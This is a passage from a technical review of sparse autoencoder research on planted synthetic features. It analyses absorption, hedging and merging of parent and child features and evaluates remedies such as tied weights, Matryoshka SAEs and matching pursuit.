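A missing feature always meets this condition if it is orthogonal to the latent, but may not if it overlaps with the latent. At λ = 0.01 and q = 0.01, the upper limit is about 0.01, so a feature whose cosine with the latent is 0.15 would have to mix into it. A stronger penalty widens the permitted range.

If the missing feature is a child of the feature that latent i represents, it never fires when the latent is inactive. The range then shrinks to a single value, cos = λ/(1 − q), which a right angle doesn't satisfy. An optimal dictionary with a latent for "dog" and none for "labrador" must therefore put some of "labrador" into the "dog" latent. This derives hedging from the conditions for an optimum rather than from the best direction for a single latent. No choice of λ restores the range, which fits the earlier finding that a stronger L1 penalty didn't remove hedging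 between parent and child.

### One latent per ray

With enough latents, an SAE does not have to leave anything in the residual, and the objective favours ever narrower latents. The latent with the lowest penalty for any input points straight at that input, so a wider SAE can keep lowering the penalty by aiming new latents at single inputs. In the limit, one optimal dictionary has a latent for every data point.

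Fewer latents are enough when several data points lie on the same ray, a half-line that starts at the decoder bias. Dorrell shows that for very small λ, the best bias is the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all data points. The narrowest global optimum then uses one latent for each ray needed to reach every data point from that bias. At larger λ, inputs within distance λ of the bias need no latent, and an extra latent can help only if some input still has a residual longer than λ.

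Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on two-dimensional, cross-shaped data, and only four latents activated, one for each arm. The equal-magnitude data of Anders and colleagues also form a cross, with the composed pairs as its arms. For the four independent features of *Broken Latents*, the geometric median is zero and the rays are the 15 combinations counted earlier. When magnitudes vary independently, there is no limit to the number of rays or to the splitting.

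### A check on GPT-2

Checking the conditions requires only latent activations and decoder columns, so one can test an SAE trained on a language model even though the true features are unknown. Dorrell took a standard L1 SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small, trained on web text, and tested 3,700 of its more active latents. None of the roughly 14 million pairs violated the condition, and neither did any of the sampled sets of up to 100 latents.

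The same SAE did produce violations on activations unlike its training data. Dorrell found more of them at layers further from the one it was trained on. French and German Wikipedia and computer code also produced violations, but English Wikipedia did not. On French text, for example, a latent that normally detects French loan words fired very widely, including every time a latent for words such as "as" and "like" fired, which made the two parent and child.

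This is consistent with training having reached an optimum, but it is not strong evidence that it did. A pair of latents usually passes if each fires at moderate strength without the other on at least one input, which is easy to satisfy in a large sample of text. Latents that mix many features could pass as easily as latents that each represent one feature. The check does show that the trained SAE had no strict hierarchies among the tested latents, as one would expect if it had removed them by absorption or splitting.

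### Guarantees for sparse features

When the planted directions are already known, finding out which features are present is a solved problem under certain conditions, and correlations don't affect the answer. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written to interest mathematicians in the field, states the classical theorem. Let the columns of D be m planted directions in n dimensions, and suppose that

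(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Dx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most 2s nonzero entries, where δ < 1/√2. Then any x with at most s nonzero entries is the unique solution of

minimise Σⱼ |zⱼ| subject to Dz = Dx

Random directions are very likely to meet the requirement once n is somewhat larger than s log(m/s). The theorem applies to each input separately, so it holds no matter how often two features fire together. Correlation becomes a problem only when the directions have to be learned.

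For that harder task, Levine poses the open problem of when the minimisers of an L1 objective recover correlated directions and when they merge them. The answer is known for the small case of two features, one nested in the other. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports that Levine's wider research agenda contains a proof that the best dictionary for this case under exact coding has one column along the parent and one along the normalised sum of parent and child. This is the fully absorbed solution calculated earlier.

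At the other extreme, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proves that an SAE's optimum can match the planted features exactly. The theorem covers a tied SAE without biases or an L1 term, and features that fire independently. As features become extremely rare, inputs with more than one active feature contribute negligibly to the loss. When a feature fires alone, the latent aligned with it receives the feature's full magnitude. If no two planted directions have a positive cosine, every other latent receives zero or less, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The planted directions therefore minimise the loss, and they are the only minimum if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features.

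The paper also gives an example of what goes wrong when features are less sparse. The first of three features has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. If they fire at 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, an SAE with perfect decoder directions outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0, because the second and third features largely cancel in the input. No encoder could distinguish this input from one in which the second feature fired at 0.2 and the third didn't fire.

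These assumptions allow little superposition. In n dimensions, at most 2n directions can have pairwise cosines that are all zero or negative, so 64 dimensions could hold only 128 such features. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent reaches the minimum it describes.

### An experiment that found neither recovery nor merging

Plascencia's preprint of September 2026 is the most direct test so far of training at a larger scale. It runs an experiment that Levine's agenda specified in advance, with 256 planted features in 64 dimensions that have random directions and magnitudes between 1 and 2. Each feature fires independently on one input in 32, so about eight fire per input. The features form 128 candidate pairs, and in a chosen share γ of them, the experimenter makes one feature the child of the other, so that the child never fires without its parent.

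The SAEs had a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and no decoder bias. The full design combines eleven values of γ, five penalties from 0.0001 to 0.01 and three widths (128, 256 and 512 latents), giving 165 settings. Plascencia trained 20 SAEs in each of ten settings with the prescribed optimiser, which computes every update from all 262,144 training inputs.

The definitions of success and failure were numerical:

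- An SAE recovers the dictionary if every planted feature has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.
- A latent merges two features if a positive combination of their directions, with a weight of at least 0.1 on each, comes within 0.05 of its decoder column, and its cosine with each feature is at most 0.9.

None of the 200 SAEs recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merge. Only 215 of the 51,200 possible feature matches reached 0.95. Yet the reconstruction error was at most about 0.1% of the input's squared magnitude. The table lists six of the ten settings, with the number of active latents calculated from the reported densities.

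| Share nested (γ) | Penalty λ | Latents | Median best cosine | Features with a cosine of at least 0.90 | Active latents per input | Active features per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0 | 123 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 2 | 80 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 23 | 115 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0 | 122 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 0 | 115 | 4.1 |
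| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 34 | 120 | 6.1 |

As a fraction of the SAE's width, the codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the planted ones. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. A set of 256 random directions would give a median best cosine of about 0.34, so the latents were closer to the planted features than random directions would be, but did not match them.

Doubling the number of updates in the best-aligned setting with 256 latents barely changed the median cosine, from 0.727 to 0.729. Ordinary minibatch training, which uses a random sample of the data for each update, reached 0.739 in that setting and ran about 64 times faster. Plascencia then used minibatch training to train another 3,300 SAEs across all 165 settings. Again there was no recovery and no merge, although a third of these SAEs had only 128 latents and could not have recovered 256 features. The best setting matched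 4.6% of the features.

Most of these latents are probably merged in the broad sense, since their directions lie between many planted ones. But the clean two-feature mixture that the two-feature theorem predicts never appeared. The theorem concerns exact coding, and an SAE with an encoder has a different objective, so, as Plascencia points out, the result doesn't show that training missed the minimum of the objective it was given.

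### What a one-layer encoder can compute

The densities in the table show that the encoders were not solving the exact-coding problem even for their own decoders. In 64 dimensions, any 65 decoder columns are linearly dependent. If more than 64 latents are active, one can shift activation among them, without changing the reconstruction or raising the L1 penalty, until one of them reaches zero. There is therefore always a best code with at most 64 active latents, but the trained SAEs averaged between 75 and 123. Plascencia counted any activation above 0.00000001, so some of the excess may be activations too small to affect the loss much.

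A rough calculation suggests why a one-layer encoder has trouble producing the planted code even when it has the planted directions. Suppose a latent's encoder row equals its planted direction. In 64 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.125, so eight other features active at magnitudes between 1 and 2 add random interference with a standard deviation of about 0.54. A bias that blocks everything below 1, the weakest strength of a real feature, would let through about eight false detections per input, as many as there are active features. It would also miss weak features whenever the interference was negative. Under a light penalty, a dense code that reconstructs the input almost exactly may well have a lower loss.

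The early absorption experiments avoided this difficulty because their features were at right angles or nearly so. A simple encoder could compute the absorbed solution exactly, and training found it. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* similarly separates two sources of failure. It finds that the sparse-reconstruction objective alone can favour merging and splitting, and that a single-ReLU encoder adds a further gap when it cannot approximate the ideal rule for when a latent should fire.

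Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested how much of the failure comes from the encoder. They planted more sparse features than there were dimensions and compared SAEs with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best L1 code separately for each input. Given the planted dictionary, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly, with an MCC of at least 0.95 for up to 10,000 features. But when they kept a trained SAE's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with FISTA, recovery hardly improved. They conclude that the dictionary is the main problem, because its columns point in the wrong directions.

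Replacing the encoder after training doesn't rule it out as the cause of a poor dictionary, however, because the SAE learned its decoder while relying on the original encoder. In another of their comparisons, classical dictionary learning, which uses FISTA during training as well as afterwards, reached an MCC of about 0.98 with 100 features in 47 dimensions and ten active at a time. It needed only about 1,000 training inputs, while the SAEs didn't match it with any amount of data. This makes the encoder a likely cause of bad dictionaries at this size. With 5,000 features, classical dictionary learning failed too, and its columns had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the planted directions. Exact coding during training is therefore not enough for large dictionaries.

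### Other explanations for the diffuse phase

About eight active features per input is a lot for 64 dimensions, but probably not too many in principle. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that recovery changed sharply when the ratio of dimensions to features passed about 2ρ ln(1/ρ), where ρ is the fraction of features that are active. For eight of 256 features, this threshold is 0.22. The ratio in Plascencia's data is 0.25, which is just high enough for the average input but too low for the roughly one in four with ten or more active features. With every pair nested, the average drops to 4.1 active features and the threshold to 0.13, but the best match rate in the minibatch runs was still only 4.5%, so too many active features can't be the whole explanation.

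The penalties may have been too light. At λ = 0.01, the largest value in the grid, the penalty on the planted code for eight features is about 0.12, which is small compared with the input's squared magnitude of around 19. Conjecture's SAEs failed in the same way when the penalty was too low, but the two papers scale their coefficients differently, so the range that worked for Conjecture can't be applied directly here. Raising λ alone may not help. With 256 latents and half the pairs nested, alignment was best at λ = 0.003 and fell at 0.01, where the codes also became denser. Plascencia notes that this is consistent with L1 shrinkage, but the experiment didn't isolate shrinkage, and stronger penalties remain untested.

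Some merging could go undetected because the thresholds are strict. Magnitudes range from 1 to 2, so a parent always has at least half its child's strength. With two latents per pair and a very light penalty, the best exact-coding solution is therefore partial absorption, in which the child's latent points along the child plus half of the parent. If the planted directions are at right angles, this latent has a cosine of 0.894 with the child, just under the 0.9 limit for a merge. A cosine of 0.06 between parent and child lifts it above the limit, and the latent then counts as neither a merge nor a recovery. Heavier penalties favour more mixing, which the test would detect. But if partial absorption were common, a large share of the nested children would have a latent with a cosine near 0.9, and on average at most 34 of the 256 features did. A looser threshold would change some labels, but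 it would not turn the diffuse phase into a merged one.

Nesting had little visible effect, but the experiment was poorly suited to detecting one. An ordinary feature fires on one input in 32, whereas a nested child fires on one in 1,024, because its own coin flip and its parent's must both succeed. Raising γ therefore makes half of the paired features both dependent and much rarer, and either change could affect alignment. This rarity also reduces the benefit of merging. Even with every pair nested, partial absorption of this kind would lower the planted code's total L1 penalty by only about 1%, compared with 12% in the earlier two-feature example. The SAEs also failed to recover the features when no pair was nested, so the absence of merges is weak evidence about how nesting affects an SAE that can otherwise find its features.

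All 3,500 SAEs used the same random draw of planted directions. The 20 runs in each setting differed only in their starting weights, so their close agreement shows that the choice of random starting weights hardly matters, but not whether another draw of planted directions would give different results. Plascencia lists new draws, exact-coding comparisons and children with matched frequencies as next steps. Starting some SAEs from the planted directions, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did in their five-feature experiment, would be especially informative. If training moved away from them towards a lower loss, the SAE's objective would favour the diffuse solution. If it stayed there with a lower loss than the diffuse SAEs, training from a random start would be failing to reach the solution the objective prefers.

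## Whether changing the objective or the architecture removes the failure

If a change to the SAE stops it merging features, that is also evidence about what caused the merging. The strength of the evidence depends on whether anything else changed at the same time and on which failure the planted data could produce. For example, testing a remedy only on SAEs with enough latents for all the planted features doesn't show whether it prevents hedging.

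### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Because absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* repeated its four-feature experiment with a tied SAE. The tied SAE recovered all four features, including the parent and child. It also recovered all ten features in a nine-dimensional space, although the reconstruction error was no longer zero.

With orthogonal features, tying works because a tied latent along the parent's direction d₁ receives an input of 1 whether the activation is d₁ or d₁ + d₂, so no bias can silence it only when the child is present. A negative weight on d₂ could silence it, but the same weight would appear in the decoder, and the latent would then subtract some of the child whenever the parent fired alone.

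Tying also prevented combination latents for independent features in chanind and Till's experiment with eight latents and four such features. An untied SAE had learned a combination latent in this setup, but a tied SAE learned one latent per feature, and its other four latents died. The tied SAE still recovered every feature after chanind and Till made two of the features children of a third.

All these runs used the L1 penalty, so the penalty alone isn't enough to produce merged latents. The encoder must also be able to switch one latent off in response to another feature. This fits Till's original argument, which relied on such inhibitory weights.

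### Twenty features and five latents

Tied SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2b nevertheless showed what looked like absorption. To find out why, chanind and Till planted 20 orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and gave the SAE only five latents. Firing probability rose with the feature's index, up to 0.3, while magnitude fell from 20 to 1. Leaving out a feature adds its firing probability times its squared magnitude to the expected reconstruction error, and this product is largest for features 4 to 8. When all the features fired independently, tied and untied SAEs both learned exactly those five.

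The researchers then made feature 12 fire whenever feature 5 or feature 7 did. Feature 12 is too weak to get its own latent. In the tied SAE, the latents for features 5 and 7 each gained a positive component of feature 12 and a negative component of the other. The researchers suggest that the negative components compensate when both features fire, because the two latents would otherwise add feature 12 twice.

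The negative parts also keep the latents orthogonal. If two latents each contain an amount a of feature 12, they overlap by a², and subtracting a²/2 of the other latent's main feature from each cancels the overlap. Orthogonality helps reconstruction in a tied SAE because an input along one latent also activates any latent that overlaps with it. The trained latents were orthogonal, even though two of them were merged.

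This is hedging with the usual roles reversed, since the children have latents and the parent does not. Tying the encoder to the decoder can't prevent it because hedging changes both in the same way. The run with independent features used the same five latents and had no mixing, so having too few latents causes mixing only when the features are also dependent.

In another run, the parent was feature 6, the most valuable feature. The SAE merged features 5, 6 and 7 into two latents, which freed a latent that it used for feature 3. All five latents were in use, so counting them would not reveal the problem.

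### Penalising similarity between latents

Till proposed penalizing the absolute cosine similarity between latents. This penalty would have nothing to penalize in the five-latent SAE, whose merged latents are already orthogonal. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders and colleagues tested two versions on their two exclusive pairs of features in two dimensions. One used the mean cosine over all pairs of decoder columns and the other used the mean absolute cosine, and neither helped.

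The first version cannot help, because for four columns of length 1,

Σ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) = (‖w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄‖² − 4) / 2, summed over the six pairs

The penalty is smallest whenever the columns add up to zero. The planted axes meet this condition, as do the diagonals and every other rotation of two opposite pairs. The penalty therefore fixes the angles between latents but not their orientation. The L1 term determines the orientation, and it is lower for the diagonals when every input contains a pair of features.

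When the penalty used absolute cosines, some SAEs learned the same composed pairs and others ended up with two identical latents. An identical pair and an opposite pair both have an absolute cosine of 1, so a wasted latent gets the same penalty as a useful one. The penalty also discourages the duplicate from moving. Suppose two latents point the same way and the other two lie at right angles to them. The duplicate's absolute cosines with the other three latents add up to 1. To reach the unused direction, it has to pass through 45 degrees, where the sum rises to 2.12.

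Anders and colleagues say that the penalty might still help in other models. Absorption is a better candidate, since the absorbed latents d₁ and (d₁ + d₂)/√2 have a cosine of 0.71 where the planted pair has 0. If the loss includes κ|cos| for the pair, the planted directions beat every solution on the path to absorption once

κ > λ P(both)

In the example where parent and child fire together on 10% of inputs, setting κ to one tenth of the L1 coefficient is enough to remove the failure. This assumes the planted directions are orthogonal. If they overlap, the penalty pushes the latents away from them.

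### Penalising weak activations

The hedged latents in the five-latent SAE could be recognised by their activations. The latent for feature 7 fired strongly when feature 7 was present and weakly when feature 12 was present without it. The negative part of feature 5 split each of these levels in two, so the latent's activation histogram had four peaks, whereas a clean latent's had one.

chanind and Till built a loss that doesn't require knowing the true features. They track each latent's largest activation over the past 50 batches and set a threshold at 0.7 times that value. Whenever the latent fires below the threshold, the loss penalises the overlap between its direction and the input. Inputs that contain feature 12 but not feature 7 then push feature 12 out of the latent. The penalty starts after 50 million samples of ordinary training and increases to full strength over the next 50 million.

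With feature 12 as the parent, the tied SAE recovered features 4 to 8 perfectly. With feature 6 as the parent, every latent was clean, but none represented feature 6, and the latent that had learned feature 3 during ordinary training still represented it. The researchers suspect that the new loss makes it hard for a latent to move from one feature to another. The results were about the same when the features were embedded in 19 dimensions, where any two had a cosine of about ±0.05.

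These runs change the objective but keep the number of latents at five, so having too few latents does not make hedging unavoidable. Hedging reduces the squared error when there are too few latents, but another term in the objective can outweigh that reduction, with somewhat worse reconstruction as a result.

The method didn't work well on language models. The post suggests that the peaks overlap in these models, or that each latent has absorbed too many features. It adds that the highest peak may not belong to the intended feature. The toy features also had fixed magnitudes, which keeps the peaks sharp. If a feature's magnitude were uniform between 0 and 1, about 70% of the genuine firings of a perfect latent would fall below the threshold, and the loss would push the latent away from its own feature.

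### Matryoshka SAEs

An ordinary SAE loses no accuracy when absorption silences the parent's latent. The design that Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, propose makes this silence expensive. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several prefix lengths m₁ < m₂ < … < L, where L is the full width. The first m₁ latents have to reconstruct the input by themselves, as do the first m₂, and so on:

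Loss = Σₘ ‖a − âₘ‖², summed over the prefix lengths

where âₘ uses only the first m latents. The toy version also adds an L1 penalty for each prefix.

Suppose the inner prefix contains only the parent's latent, and the full SAE also has a latent for the child. When both features fire, the inner prefix has a squared error of 2 if the parent's latent is silent and 1 if it is active. Keeping that latent silent reduces the inner penalty by λ and the outer one by 0.59λ. Absorption therefore lowers the total loss only if λ exceeds 0.63, which is far above the coefficients used in the experiments that produced absorption.

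The toy data had 20 features arranged in a tree, in 20 dimensions, with about 1.23 active per input. The ordinary SAE and the Matryoshka SAE both had 20 latents. For the Matryoshka SAE, the researchers drew ten prefix lengths at random for each batch, favouring short ones and always including the full width. They also adjusted its sparsity penalty to keep L0 at its true value.

The ordinary SAE showed absorption, with parent latents not firing whenever a child fired. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents stayed active, and each latent matched one planted direction, with small amounts of others mixed in. On Gemma-2-2b, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.05 on an absorption measure based on words' first letters, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It explained slightly less of the variance, 70% compared with 72%.

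Bussmann and colleagues attribute the failure to the standard objective rather than to poor optimisation, and the result supports them for hierarchical features. They also expect the nested losses to discourage composed latents such as "red triangle", but their tree does not test this because it contains no independent features that always appear in combination.

### Absorption traded for hedging

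The inner prefix of a Matryoshka SAE is itself an SAE with too few latents. In another experiment, chanind and Till trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent that fired on 30% of inputs, two children that each fired on 40% of the parent's inputs, and one independent feature. The latent excluded the independent feature but mixed both children into the parent. With these numbers, the earlier eigenvector calculation gives each child 0.48 times the parent's weight, so the latent's cosine with the parent is only about 0.83. A Matryoshka SAE whose inner prefix looked like this would start from a merged latent. They note that the problem should be milder if each child is usually absent when its parent fires.

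Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging. In the encoder of the parent's latent, absorption adds a negative weight on the child and hedging a positive one. They therefore propose giving each level its own weight βₘ, so that the two can cancel:

Loss = Σₘ βₘ (‖a − âₘ‖² + λSₘ)

Here Sₘ is the sparsity penalty on the first m latents. Setting every βₘ to 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE, and setting every inner weight to 0 gives an ordinary SAE.

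The test used a planted parent feature that fired on 25% of inputs and three child features that each fired on 15% of the inputs where the parent fired. All four feature directions were orthogonal. The SAE had four latents and one inner level, which contained only the parent's latent. When that latent learned from the inner loss alone, its encoder gained positive amounts of all three children. With the inner loss weighted at β = 0, it gained negative amounts. At β = 0.25 the two effects nearly cancelled, and the SAE was almost perfect.

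The researchers started every run from the planted solution, so the experiment shows that training stays near it at this β but doesn't show that training would find it. They also used the known features to choose β, which isn't possible with a language model, where the features aren't known in advance.

A single weight was no longer enough when the children fired on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs. The best compromise, β = 0.17, left slight hedging of the most common child and slight absorption of the rarest. The earlier one-latent formula suggests that this happens because the amount of each child that lowers the inner error most equals the share of the parent's inputs on which that child fires, whereas the negative weight that silences the parent's latent is the same for every child. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a separate weight for each latent might do better.

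On Gemma-2-2b they trained SAEs with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step inwards. SAEs with a multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, did better than standard Matryoshka SAEs and ordinary SAEs at detecting concepts with few latents and at removing one concept without disturbing others. They also had low absorption. Scores on a second removal test, which should measure much the same thing, were better at higher multipliers, and they could not explain the difference.

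This remedy gives clearer evidence than the others that both proposed causes are real, because changing one weight moved the same latent, on the same data, from absorption to hedging.

### Selecting latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once. Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects them in sequence. The residual r starts as the input. At each step the encoder picks the latent j whose direction has the largest product with r, then updates

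hⱼ ← hⱼ + wⱼ · r

r ← r − (wⱼ · r) wⱼ

In the toy experiments, it stops when the residual is shorter than 0.05 or the set of active latents no longer changes. The encoder and decoder share their weights, and the SAE has no target for L0.

Costa and colleagues used the feature tree of Bussmann and colleagues with new firing rates. Three parents each fired on 20% of inputs and eight childless features each on 5%, and every input contained exactly one of these eleven. Each parent had three mutually exclusive children, each firing on 20% of the parent's inputs. Magnitudes varied around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. They also set the cosine between sibling directions to 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. They call this correlation, but it doesn't change the firing pattern.

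The sequential SAE recovered every direction and activation exactly at overlaps of 0 and 0.3. It recovered part of the structure at 0.6, and all the SAEs did badly at 0.9. The L1 and BatchTopK SAEs mixed parent features into their children's latents at every overlap.

The Matryoshka SAE was inconsistent. At zero overlap, two of the four runs that Costa and colleagues display failed altogether, perhaps because training was shorter than in the original experiment (15,000 steps instead of 40,000). Where the SAE avoided absorption, sibling latents gained negative components of one another. Hedging would explain this. If the parent's latent contains an amount s of each child, the latent for one child has to subtract s of each of the other two. At s = 0.2, two sibling latents would have a cosine of −0.39.

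The BatchTopK result helps with a question left open by the earlier absorption experiment at k = 2, because the BatchTopK SAE had the true L0 of 1.36. When a child fired, the SAE still activated both latents, but the parent latent's activation was too weak. This is the ambiguity in the child's direction described earlier, with r between −1 and 0. As long as the parent feature is strong enough to keep that activation positive, the planted pair does no better than the mixed pair on squared error or the number of active latents. The mixing here therefore supports the view that the data do not single out the planted features.

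Matching pursuit resolves the ambiguity by adding the assumption that latents used together are orthogonal. After the first selection, the residual is orthogonal to the chosen latent. A second step can remove all of that residual only if the second latent points along it, so two latents can reconstruct freely varying magnitudes in two steps only if they are orthogonal. For example, suppose the SAE has latents along d_p and (d_p + d_c)/√2, and the input is 1.5d_p + 1.2d_c. Matching pursuit selects the diagonal latent first and the parent's latent second, which leaves an error of −0.15d_c, whereas the planted pair, d_p and d_c, leaves no error.

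Costa and colleagues planted parent and child features at right angles, and they cite evidence that these features are also orthogonal in language models. If a model's parent and child directions overlapped, training would push the sequential SAE towards an orthogonal pair instead. The result also depends on the features' magnitudes. If these were fixed at 1, the absorbed pair would reconstruct every input in a single step, and the planted pair would no longer have lower squared error.

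The experiment doesn't show that sequential selection was necessary, because tying the weights had already removed absorption in simpler hierarchies. An ordinary tied SAE on the same tree would have been a useful control. Sequential selection also wouldn't prevent hedging. With a single latent, its reconstruction is the projection of the input onto w, which is the case where the best latent lay 17 degrees from the parent. Costa and colleagues present the design as a way to test an assumption about structure rather than as a better SAE, and they warn that greedy selection may be brittle under heavy noise.

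### Bias adaptation and identifiable SAEs

The last two proposals come with theorems, but their evidence about dependent features is limited. Chen and colleagues' bias adaptation replaces both the L1 penalty and TopK, and they prove that a version of it recovers all the planted features under their data model. But when they tested co-occurring features, recovery dropped sharply near a threshold level of co-occurrence that parent and child features far exceed.

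Controlling how often latents fire could in principle discourage absorption. In the earlier example, the parent is present on 40% of inputs, but an absorbed parent's latent fires on only 30%. But using this difference would require knowing the parent's true frequency.

The identifiable SAE of Nelson and colleagues is a modified TopK SAE that keeps the k activations largest in absolute value, so a latent can be active with a negative sign. One latent could then represent both features of a planted pair of opposite directions in the data of Anders and colleagues, and distinguish them only by its sign. Nelson and colleagues report lower reconstruction error and better agreement between training runs than for standard TopK SAEs.

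Their theory also rests on two conditions that conflict in a hierarchy. The first requires that, for every latent, two independently drawn inputs can share that latent and no other. The planted directions fail this for a child, since any two inputs that share the child also share the parent. Fully absorbed latents satisfy it. The second is the length condition from the classical theorem that Levine states, with its tolerance δ, applied only to combinations of latents drawn from two inputs. An orthogonal parent and child satisfy it with δ = 0, but the absorbed pair needs δ = 0.71. So the guarantee does not cover the planted solution, and it covers the absorbed one only very loosely.

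The table lists what each remedy achieved on dependent features.

| Remedy | Planted structure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tied weights | Parent with one or two children, at least one latent per feature | Recovered all features |
| Tied weights | 20 features, five latents, one parent of two children | Mixed the parent into the children's latents |
| Cosine penalty | Two exclusive pairs in two dimensions | No improvement; some latents became duplicates |
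| Weak-activation loss | The same 20 features and five latents | Clean latents, but a valuable parent could lose its latent |
| Matryoshka SAE | Tree of 20 features | Removed absorption in the original test; unreliable in a later one, with negative mixing between siblings |
| Reweighted Matryoshka SAE | One parent with three children | Nearly perfect with equally common children; slight hedging and absorption with unequal ones |
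| Sequential selection | Tree of 20 features with overlapping siblings | Exact recovery up to an overlap of 0.3, partial at 0.6, poor at 0.9 |
| Bias adaptation | 256 features with varying co-occurrence | Recovery dropped sharply near the threshold |
| Identifiable SAE | Theory only; strict hierarchies violate an assumption | No guarantee for a planted parent and child |

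## Whether the effects hold in large synthetic data and in language models

Most of the experiments so far used at most twenty planted features, with one kind of dependence at a time. A language model probably has many thousands of features, which co-occur, exclude one another, form hierarchies and overlap in direction all at once. Under those conditions, an effect that dominates a small experiment may be negligible, or other effects may hide it.

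### Five kinds of SAE on 16,384 features

The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso combines all these structures in one dataset, where the trees and correlated features overlap in 768 dimensions. Features fire on between 0.05% and 40% of inputs, and about 34 are active at a time.

The researchers trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, as well as matching pursuit SAEs, which use the sequential design of Costa and colleagues. L0 ranged from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each value. Every SAE had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

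No SAE recovered as many features as it had latents. The researchers scored latents by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, peaked at about 0.88. Logistic regression classifiers trained with labels on the same kind of vectors reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear readout can detect those features almost perfectly. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because each classifier's firing threshold was chosen to maximise its F1, whereas a latent counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

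Of the remedies in the previous section, Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC at this scale, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which had recovered a tree of 20 features exactly, had the best reconstruction but poor F1 and MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. In smaller spaces, where features overlap more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but its latents got worse, while every other design explained less. This is probably because 4,096 latents cover a small space more densely, so an encoder that repeatedly selects the best remaining match more often selects one that fits by accident. The matching pursuit results aren't exactly comparable with the earlier one, because this version always takes a fixed number of steps, whereas the original stops early once the residual is small.

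The Matryoshka result may somewhat overstate how well the method would do on a language model. The innermost prefix had 128 latents, one for each root of the 128 trees in the data, and the roots are the most common features. Nobody could arrange this match for a language model. The ranking stayed the same with a deeper hierarchy, but that hierarchy also had 128 roots.

### How much correlation the benchmark contains

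The researchers then changed one property of the data at a time and trained SAEs at an L0 of 25.

| Property | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation scale | 0 to 0.25 | Variance explained rises, except for Matryoshka SAEs; F1 falls slightly; MCC is mixed |
| Number of shared factors behind the correlations | 1 to 100 | Negligible |
| Standard deviation of magnitudes | 0.5 to 10 | MCC rises and F1 falls |
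| Hierarchy | Six levels below the root, two children per parent | Same ranking of designs |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret the higher variance explained and lower F1 as the result of SAEs exploiting correlations by mixing features, which would be expected to produce this pattern. They attribute the Matryoshka exception to dead latents. The changes were small, and they think superposition and hierarchy probably overshadow the effect of correlation.

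The range of correlations was also narrow. The generator fills the factor matrix F with random numbers of standard deviation s, the correlation scale. With 25 factors, the entries of the correlation matrix Σ have a typical size of 5s², which is 0.05 at the standard setting of s = 0.1. Larger values of s would push some features' variance above 1, so the generator shrinks the whole of F to prevent this. With 16,384 features, the shrinking should begin at about s = 0.125, where the typical entry is 0.08. If the code follows this description, raising s from 0.125 to 0.25 adds no correlation.

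For features that fire on 5% of inputs, an entry of 0.08 in Σ gives a firing correlation of about 0.02. The positively correlated pair in the hedging experiments had a correlation of 0.13, and a rare child that fires on a tenth of its parent's inputs has a correlation of about 0.3 with the parent. This supports the view that hierarchy overshadows the other correlations in these data, but it also makes the ablation weak evidence about features that are strongly correlated without forming a hierarchy. A more direct test would be to plant such pairs and report the cosine between each latent and its main feature's partner, since an average over 4,096 latents can't show which features have merged.

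### A phase boundary for families of features

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, take a more theoretical approach and ask when an SAE should represent a family of related features, such as apple, banana and pear, by a single shared direction. In this outcome, which they call absorption, a parent's latent replaces those of its children. Chanin and colleagues use the term in its usual sense for almost the reverse, where a child's latent stops the parent's from firing.

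In their model, a parent direction v has length 1, and each child has the direction

uᵢ = v + αrᵢ

where the rᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to v and to one another. The number α sets how distinct the children are. Each child fires independently, and the parent never fires separately, because it is only the part that the children share. An input with k active children is

x = kv + α Σ rᵢ, summed over the active children

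The cost is the squared error plus λ for each active latent. An SAE with a latent for every child reconstructs x exactly at a cost of λk. An SAE with only the parent's latent pays λ once but loses all the rᵢ parts, for a total of λ + α²k. The parent's latent is therefore cheaper when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, the boundary is at 0.50 for two active children and 0.31 for five.

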